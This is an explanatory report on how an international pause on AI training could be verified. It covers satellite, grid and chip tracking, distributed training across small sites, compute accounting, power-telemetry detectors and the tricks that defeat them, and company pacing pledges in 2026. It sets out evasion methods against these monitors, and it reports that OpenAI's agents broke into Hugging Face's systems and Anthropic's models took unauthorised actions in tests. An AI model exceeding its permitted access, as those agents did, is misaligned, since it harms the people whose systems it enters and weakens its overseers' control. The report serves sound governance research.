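Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is often the most visible part of a data centre. The table combines the arithmetic above with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what a satellite would detect.

| H100s on one site | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Very large plant, with an electrical substation nearby |
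| 10,000 | 290 days | Rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, odd on a small building |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. The evidence for that cut-off is thin. It comes from a single program for classifying satellite pictures, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cut-off also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

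*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could hide a large training run by putting the chips underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or building the data centre inside a power station. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers putting 100,000 H100s on the sea floor. Satellites would probably not see the warm water except in calm shallows. But the state would need shipyards that can make pressure hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries have such shipyards. It would also need some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which other countries can track. Repairs would be an even bigger problem, because many faults need a technician to fix them by hand, and when Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, the run was interrupted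 about every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheating state would more likely build underground or hide the chips in a factory.

Satellite pictures are also useful for checking claims about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of data centres in Ajman and Memphis with their owners' announcements, and finds that the pictures do not match the announcements.

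### Reading the electricity meter

A factory can hide a data centre from a satellite, but the extra load still shows up on the grid. Parshall considers a run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over two years on 20,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts. If the factory has to use at least five times as much power as the data centre hidden in it, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are big enough. These include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit all of them.

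A large, steady electricity load does not prove that anyone is training AI. Cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137, also run day and night, as do smelters, cold stores and hospitals. A state can avoid the grid by generating its own power, a possibility that Parshall sets aside. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators may make on-site generation look normal. A foreign government can read another country's meters only with the utility's help or by stealing the data.

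### Money and people

At the prices Rahman assumes, the 32,000 H100s in the example would cost about $1.6 billion, including servers and networking. A private company could hardly spend that much unnoticed, though during an investment boom the payments would look like those for any other data-centre project. The company could also split the payments among shell companies. A government could put the project in a secret military budget.

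A secret project also needs staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. Barnett (*The Closing Window*, 2026) thinks a state would struggle to recruit the best of them unnoticed. But researchers also leave for other jobs or for classified work that a treaty allows. Technicians, builders and suppliers know less than researchers about a site's purpose but more about its location.

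Some of the people who know about a hidden run might report it. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result, and the Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of smuggled chips. Rahman rates such programmes highly against companies but poorly against states, which can isolate or threaten their staff. Several scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans and told no authority, though they had little to fear from him.

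Koopmanschap and Barten considered all these methods together but gave no overall probability of detection. They expect sites of about 10,000 H100s to be detected if nobody hides them, but think no one could fully rule out a well-hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000. If the probability of detecting a well-hidden site (*d*) were 50 per cent, which is only a guess, finding nothing would lower an initial suspicion of 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

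### Following the chips

Several authors prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that secret data centres may be hard to find, and that many small ones can work together as one large one. Most data centres do not train AI, but every large training run needs the chips.

The chips also come from very few places. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, and three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could count every new chip and track it to a registered data centre. If that worked, a government would only have to search for chips sold before the count began.

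Counting chips also sets an upper limit on how many a cheat could have, which no satellite search can do. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is 30 times as many as the example needs.

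Even very good tracking may miss too many chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could together find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because big data centres are conspicuous. Missing 1.5 per cent of today's 20.2 million chips would leave about 300,000 untracked, enough for nine runs like the example at once. A discussion of the same plan, *additional research for plan a*, mentions a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of discovery. That much computing power could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two days.

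Chips can go missing in at least three ways. One is that smugglers sell them without proper records. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China this way, and even the low end is three times what the example needs.

Governments may also stock up on chips before a pause begins, much as the nuclear powers hurried to test in the autumn of 1958. Barnett warns that they may keep chips at military sites and refuse to let anyone count them. Sales records would show that someone bought these chips, but not where they are now.

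The last gap is domestic production, because China's Huawei makes its own AI chips. A rival would have to trust China's production figures or inspect the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for advanced chips today, because such plants are so large and complicated. Under-reporting a known factory's output seems easier.

Registration also takes time. Scher and colleagues propose registering sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those with 100 by about day 100, and the smallest only in the second year. A patient cheat with many small sites could finish most of a training run before those sites had to be registered.

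### Many small sites

The draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. This threshold fits the ban on training at 10²⁴ FLOP, because 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to reach that total.

The obvious way around this rule is to distribute training across several sites. In an ordinary data centre, the chips exchange their corrections to the model after every batch, over links of 400 gigabits a second or more. With the DiLoCo method, each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 20 steps. The sites then compress their changes and average them. This exchange fits through a connection of 100 megabits a second, less than an average American home's download speed. The treaty forbids this too,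 since the sites are working together. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that someone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger.

Spreading a run across many sites wastes computation. Each site trains its own copy of the model, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can produce a model worse than any of them. Each site must also fit a whole copy in memory, so the cheat has to use a small model and train it for much longer than is efficient. Rahman built a simulator to estimate these losses for sites no more powerful than 16 H100s, running for up to two years. The third column of the table gives the size of an ordinary run that would produce an equally good model. The last column adds a calculation of how many random inspections would give a 95 per cent chance of reaching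 at least one site, if the sites were hidden among 100,000 buildings.

| Computation | Sites | Equivalent ordinary run | Hardware cost | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 78,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million | 8,400 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 101 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91 million | 2,900 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million | 480 |
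| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion | 64 |

Two small clusters and $1.6 million are therefore enough to break the draft treaty's own limit, and random inspection is nearly useless against such clusters. Larger runs quickly become poor value. Going from 34 sites to 4,706 costs more than a hundred times as much, but the resulting model is equivalent to one trained with only about three times the computation. Those 4,706 sites would hold about 75,000 H100s, while about 2,000 in a single building could do the same work in two years.

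These figures depend on the speed of the connections between sites. At one gigabit a second, a cheat could reach 10²⁵ FLOP with 16 sites for $13 million. At 10 megabits a second, the same run would take more than 3,000 sites and $2.8 billion. Limiting internet speeds would therefore work very well, but it would also slow down ordinary households, and Rahman rejects it.

The larger figures are also extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and the simulator applies them to networks with up to 250 times as many copies. Better methods could make distributed training more efficient than the table suggests.

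#### Finding a 16-chip site

Rahman expected sites this small to escape electrical and thermal detection. Parshall, writing six months later, was more optimistic about finding them. Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use far less power at night than during the day. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

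Canadian experience supports this. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. They did so at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent.

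A cluster that shares a larger customer's meter is harder to find, so inspectors have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, that takes about 30,000 inspections a year, roughly as many as the US workplace-safety agency carries out. But even a successful visit may find only 16 chips, which the treaty allows anyone to own. Investigators would still have to show what they had detected, as they would with a faint tremor.

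#### MIRI's remedies

Rahman, at MIRI, proposes a limit on memory as well as computing power. Fifty older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of fast memory instead of 1,280, so they can hold a much larger model. If owners had to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the largest model that fits on an unregistered site would shrink from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A cheater would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model. The cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would rise by about half, though MIRI said in an earlier summary that it would nearly double.

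That would not stop a rich cheat, but running five times as many sites takes more staff and more purchases, and each hire or purchase is another chance of discovery. Rahman would combine the memory limit with a register of chips, rewards for informants and short-notice inspections. Future chips could also help inspectors confirm their location. A chip would answer coded messages from several known servers, and the delay would set a maximum distance from each server, because no signal travels faster than light. Most chips already sold cannot do this. Inspectors would also have to visit several suspected sites at once, because newer forms of distributed training can continue when one site drops out.

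Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much, because the sites could encrypt their exchanges and disguise their pattern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise predicts that small sites would weaken inspections, but suggests that informants and records of who has held each chip would still work.

### One run, many accounts

Someone without chips could try to hide a large training run on rented ones. To stay below a reporting limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they could divide a 10²⁶ FLOP run into eleven jobs, each continuing from where the last one stopped, and place them with different cloud companies under different names. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a bank deposit so that no single payment has to be reported. The jobs could also run at the same time and exchange updates,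 or be disguised as other work such as weather forecasting.

Seferis and Fist expect regulators to be able to catch a hidden training run that is split among several companies that rent out chips. They assume fewer than ten companies can host a frontier run. These companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. If they also checked their customers' identities and shared reports of large jobs, someone could add up the parts of a split run. The aim is to delay a cheat for three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

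This is convincing for a private customer dealing with cooperative companies, but it does not help if a government owns the cloud company or tells it what to report. It also depends on large jobs being rare, and distributed training lets a cheat use jobs too small for anyone to report.

### A limit that loosens every year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in just over four. A secret project could then train it in 90 days with 320 H100s instead of 32,000. At the fastest rate, the same hundredfold drop would take less than 14 months.

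Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. Newer models also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training does not cover.

So a fixed limit becomes less strict even if everyone obeys it. Governments can lower it, but then they have to monitor many more sites, including much smaller ones. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. In Rahman's treaty scenario, such restrictions slow the improvement to 50 per cent a year, and the hundredfold fall takes about 11 years. But a researcher can work out a better method with far less equipment than a large training run needs. To detect this, Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, which makes the problem similar to the one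 the biologists faced in 1974.

### Compared with a nuclear test

| | Underground nuclear test | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Less than a second | Weeks to about two years |
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Thousands of AI chips |
| Signal at a distance | Seismic waves | Cooling equipment, heat and electricity use |
| Innocent look-alikes | Earthquakes and mining blasts | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories |
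| Ways to hide it | A large cavity | A bunker, a host factory or many small sites |
| What remains | A cavity and radioactive rock | A computer file |

Seismologists learned to tell bombs from earthquakes because the two shake the ground differently. No similar difference is visible from outside a data centre. The same chips do much the same arithmetic and give off the same heat whether they are training a model or answering users' questions. A fast electricity meter may detect the rhythm of training, as Parshall reports, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements would work against a state trying to disguise its training runs.

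The length of a training run helps monitors less than it seems to because, as with a series of hidden nuclear tests, the chances of detecting it on different days may not be independent. A bunker that hides the run from a satellite on the first day will probably still hide it on the ninetieth, so new evidence is more likely to come from a different source, such as a technician who decides to talk.

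Monitors also have to detect a training run before it ends. Seismic stations can record an underground nuclear test within minutes, and the evidence underground lasts for years. After a training run, however, the owner can move the chips or put them to permitted work. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive, and Barnett notes that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more to train. An inspector who arrives after the run ends may find the right building and still have no way to show that every copy of the weights is gone.

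## How could a known data centre prove that it was not training?

Finding a data centre shows very little about whether it is training models if its owner has permission to run it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, restricts training but allows inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do other work. Inference uses the same chips as training, so evidence that a data centre serves users doesn't prove that it only serves users. The owner has to show that none of the chips' capacity went into anything else.

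### True records and complete records

Compute accounting is an attempt to show that a known set of chips was not used for training. The owner declares every job, and inspectors check that the declared jobs were permitted and that they account for all the chips' capacity. The records have to be true, so that a job listed as a conversation with a user really was one, and complete, so that no job ran unlisted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as separate goals, and a method that achieves one may not help with the other.

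At a big site, inspectors may have to account for nearly all of the computing. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors have to account for all but 0.08 per cent of that work to be sure that no such run took place. If the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, they can leave almost 8 per cent unexplained.

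Even 8 per cent is hard to achieve, because nobody knows exactly how much work the chips should have done. Suppose the declared jobs account for 35 per cent of the chips' top speed, when a well-run site could have reached 40. The owner may have run the site inefficiently, or may have used an eighth of its achievable capacity for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the achievable speed among the unsolved research problems.

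Inspectors could use five kinds of check, most of which could work with chips that owners already have.

| Check | What it mainly tests | Can it work with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the chips down | Truth and completeness | Yes |
| Limiting connections | Completeness | Yes, after changes to the cabling |
| Tapping the network and re-running samples | Truth | Yes, though the strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
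| Measuring power and performance | Completeness | Yes, with new sensors or protected readings |
| Security features on the chip | Truth and completeness | Partly, but owners may have to replace insecure chips |

### Shutting the chips down

The crudest check is to switch everything off. Inspectors compare the chips with a register, cut the power and seal the racks that hold them. An electricity meter is then enough to show that the site is idle. The method needs no new technology and reveals no secrets. But it also stops all permitted work, and an owner who breaks the seals can restart quickly.

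David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause agreed today would probably have to close data centres and use inspectors and satellites to watch them. The other checks would let the data centres reopen. On this view, governments could pause training without those checks, but they would give up much more because the data centres would have to stay closed.

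### Limiting the connections

Racks that serve users mostly receive questions and send back answers, which contain far less data than the corrections racks exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and cap the speed of their connection to the outside world.

Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second for each rack, and the model has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a full set of corrections would take about 28 hours to send, and ordinary training sends one after every batch. But a cheat could use the low-communication methods that make distributed training possible. If each rack trained alone for five minutes and then compressed its changes to 27 gigabytes, sending them would take 45 minutes. Training would be about ten times slower, a serious handicap that still wouldn't rule out a patient cheat with many racks.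 A lower cap would slow training further, but it would also hamper legitimate data-heavy services such as video.

Inspectors could make such training harder by having the owner regularly wipe the racks' memory, prove that everything had been erased, and reload only approved models. Any training progress since the last wipe would be lost unless it had already been sent out through the slow connection. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because its disks are slow to write. Without the disks, it would take an estimated 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3 per cent of the day, but owners would have to keep permanent storage out of the racks.

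### Re-running a sample

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. In designs meant to protect the owner's secrets, the tap turns the data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes but doesn't reveal what the data was. Inspectors receive the fingerprints, and the owner stores the data and a list of jobs. Later the inspectors pick some of those jobs at random. For each one, the owner must supply the original question, the model and the program to a separate computer, which runs the job again. If the new answer's fingerprint matches the one the inspectors hold, the record of that job was true.

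Rerunning a job doesn't always produce exactly the same answer, because chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. The owner can use software that keeps the order the same. Otherwise the inspectors have to accept near matches, which makes cheating easier to hide.

Re-running can also expose training if the rules allow only jobs that start from an approved, unchanged model. Training changes the model at every step, so the second step starts from parameters that aren't on the approved list, and the separate computer can't reproduce that step.

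Inspectors need to check surprisingly few jobs. If 1 per cent of the recorded jobs are false, the chance that a random job is true is 0.99, and the chance that 300 random jobs are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So the chance of finding at least one false job is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This holds whether the site ran a million jobs or a billion. To detect a falsehood rate of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 jobs.

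Inspectors have to choose carefully what they sample, because a cheat could disguise a whole training run as one very large job among a million small ones. A random sample of 300 jobs would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. The remedy is to limit the size of a job, or to sample random hours of chip time instead of jobs. If the disguised run used a tenth of the chip time, 300 random hours would almost certainly include some of it.

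Neither remedy helps with a job that the owner left out of the records. Suppose a data centre uses 90 per cent of its capacity to answer a million questions and records every one correctly, but uses the other 10 per cent for training and records nothing. Inspectors could re-run all the recorded jobs and find nothing wrong. If 1 per cent of the records were false, re-running 300 would give a detection probability *d* of 95 per cent, so a clean sample would lower a suspicion of 10 per cent to about half of one per cent. For missing records *d* is zero, so a clean sample leaves the suspicion at 10 per cent.

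Network taps can help only if every cable has one. Inspectors could then demand an explanation for any traffic that doesn't belong to a declared job. But a training run inside a single rack might send almost nothing through the tapped cables until it had finished, so inspectors also need to know whether the chips were busy during periods recorded as idle.

### Measuring power and performance

During inference, when a model answers questions, the chips run data forward through it. Training also requires them to work backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. An operator training in secret can spread this extra work out or mix it with other jobs, but can't skip it.

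Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of these readings reveals the model or its data. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included inference, cryptocurrency mining, scientific computing and training, some of it disguised. The researchers then taught a program to tell training from everything else.

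The program was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training and raised a false alarm on 3.06 per cent of the other work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also devised 20 families of methods for disguising training, and they improved the program after each round. Its accuracy averaged about 92 per cent on families it had not encountered before. It fell below 90 per cent on five families, and was between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases.

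These error rates matter more at a large site. Suppose 10,000 chips each get one check a day, and 100 of them are secretly training. The program would flag 99 of those and about 300 chips that were not training, so only one alarm in four would be real. If 1,000 chips were training, the number of alarms would rise from the usual 300 or so to more than 1,200, and inspectors would notice. This assumes that false alarms are independent, but if an unusual workload that isn't training triggers an alarm on one chip, it will probably do so on every chip that runs it.

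A bigger weakness is that the owner controls the readings. A cloud company can use the readings to check on a customer who rents its chips, because the customer can't alter them. But a government checking on the cloud company needs hardware that stops the company from sending false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on such hardware.

An external sensor avoids this problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the electric current flowing into a chip without relying on the chip's software. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of idle time and inference and flagged anything that looked different, so the monitor needed no examples of training or of the tricks that might disguise it. Kimpson then tried five such tricks. In one test, the chip switched back and forth between declared inference and secret training.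 The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of legitimate work.

The results are impressive, but they come from only 23.4 hours of recordings. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 27,000 a day at a site with 10,000 chips, although a single alarm is not enough to estimate a rate. The method also depends on the first recording. If the owner leaves idle time out of it, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip is idle, so the mistake is obvious. But if the owner secretly trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor learns to treat training as normal and can then miss hidden training without raising any false alarms that would reveal the problem.

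### Asking the chip itself

A chip could also keep its own record. It would start only with approved software, log the programs it ran, and sign the log with a secret key stored inside it. Inspectors would check the signature. Many chips already have some of these features, because customers want protection from hackers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since no other method records as much of what a chip does.

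It also requires the most trust. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false log. A Chinese inspector reading a log from an American data centre would have to believe that Nvidia had not built in a way to forge it, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei. The data centre's owner might also fear that the supplier had left a way to shut down the chips or steal data from them.

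### Where serving turns into training

All of this assumes that training and inference are different activities, but reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models that have already learned from text, makes the distinction less clear. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Only the adjustment looks like training, because the attempts are ordinary inference, and they can take up most of the computation.

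Suppose producing the attempts takes 90 per cent of the computing and adjusting the model takes the rest. A cheat with 1,000 hidden chips could make the adjustments there and have 9,000 registered chips produce the attempts. The registered site's records would show a customer who asked many mathematics questions. Those records would be true and complete, re-running the work would reproduce the recorded answers, and the power readings would be consistent with inference. The cheat would be training with ten times as many chips as the hidden site held.

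The cheat would have to keep sending new parameters from the hidden site to the registered one, because the attempts should come from the latest version of the model. If the rules allow only a fixed list of models at the registered site, a random re-run would expose a model that had changed. Limits on incoming data would also help, though less so if the cheat could fit the changes into a small file.

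Even if a data centre runs only a fixed list of approved models, their answers can help to train a different model elsewhere. Sensors cannot detect why a customer wanted an answer. A treaty would have to limit how much training data a registered site may produce, and inspectors would have to look for signs of it in customers' questions, which are among the things owners most want to keep private.

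### Checking without seeing the secrets

Re-running a computation requires the model's parameters, which may have cost a company billions to produce, and often a user's private conversation. A military data centre holds even more sensitive information. Khrushchev regarded seismic inspectors as spies, and inspectors who could read everything in a data centre would meet the same suspicion.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting simple, narrow-purpose monitoring devices in each data centre and doing the sensitive work in a separate centre that both sides trust. Both governments could examine the trusted centre's building, machines and software. The owner of a monitored data centre would send the jobs picked by inspectors to the trusted centre, which would re-run them and release only the verdict.

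Limiting how fast data can leave the building would protect a company's models much better than its ideas. At 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years to leak out, but a page describing a new training method would take about 16 seconds.

A computer that two rivals both trust is also hard to build, because nobody can reliably prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden functions. Each side could instead bring its own machine. Both machines re-run the same job inside the sealed building, and the owner reads the inspectors' verdict before it goes out. Each government then has to trust only its own chips and the locks and cables that keep the other side's machine from communicating.

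Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a shared building. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI. The proofs would show that a company's records are true, but the company could prove every response it had sent and still be training on other chips.

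### What existed by the end of 2026

The field grew quickly in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced work.

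Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was by then building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with racks of H100s inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This arrangement is valuable because most published error rates come from people who tested their own methods against cheats they had invented. A state preparing to evade a treaty could buy the same equipment and practise defeating the checks in private.

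Estimates differ on when the tools could be ready. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, includes the division of computing power between training and inference among the things that inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". That July, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that distributed training would become nearly as efficient as ordinary training and that even secret military work might need checking.

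The AI Futures Project is more hopeful in Plan A, its proposal for joint American and Chinese regulation of AI. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for developing the technology. The initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. The day after the release, Larsen (2026) acknowledged in *Plan A* that "there's lots of work left to do".

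The two-year and five-year estimates may differ partly because the groups want to verify different things. Plan A would begin with sites that do only inference, which is easier to check than training within agreed limits. The shorter estimate still looks optimistic, because the published experiments with power and performance readings covered at most eight chips at a time and Amodo's pilot covers one rack, while the largest sites have 100,000 chips or more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers a plausible answer to every technical obstacle it identifies, but predicts that cheats will be able to get round the checks on and around the chips until there is substantial progress. It says whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner.

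Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that inference-only checks could support a global pause on training, but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into them. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed rules, such as a maximum number of FLOP. This is harder, but it would let governments allow some training to continue. If they have only inference-only checks, the one agreement they can verify is a complete halt to training at every monitored site.

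## How would an AI slowdown deal with cheating and come to an end?

By December 2026 none of the leading AI developers had agreed to a complete halt, but several had made smaller promises. These covered different activities, and most left open who would check compliance or what would end the promises.

### What the companies promised

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how AI was speeding up the company's own research. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. They expected Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. They thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not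 companies acting alone, should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July appeal signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the appeal did not ask for a stop or a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, but it committed no one to any change, so there was nothing to verify.

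The first real pauses followed security failures. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. The Axios article *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training then resumed, but some stayed suspended until staff had reviewed it by hand or updated the monitoring.

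Both companies decided on their own to pause. Outside groups analysed what had gone wrong at OpenAI, but that is different from confirming that training had stopped. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

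Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

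On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not require any company to slow down.

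In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also try out waiting 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

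| Promise | What it is | Who can check it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's essay, June | A conditional offer to slow or pause | Nobody yet | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | A request for tools | Nothing to check | Nothing to end |
| OpenAI's pause, August | A two-week pause in some training | OpenAI | A date |
| Anthropic's pause, summer | A pause in its riskier training | Anthropic | Manual review or better monitoring |
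| Amodei's plan, September | A slower pace | Evaluators inside each company | Not specified |
| White House Accord, September | Safety controls without a slowdown | Outside auditors or evaluators | Any company can drop out |
| Anthropic's delay, November | A later start for one training run | Evaluators, if they see the plans | Anthropic's judgement, after at least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | A slower pace | Evaluators, if they see how staff use the model | 14 days for each model |

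### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. In October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would host evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

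The six-week delay shows what such people could add. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Nobody could tell from satellite images or power readings, because the data centre would be busy either way. An evaluator could look up the original schedule, check what the chips were used for in November, and ask the staff who had expected to start the run.

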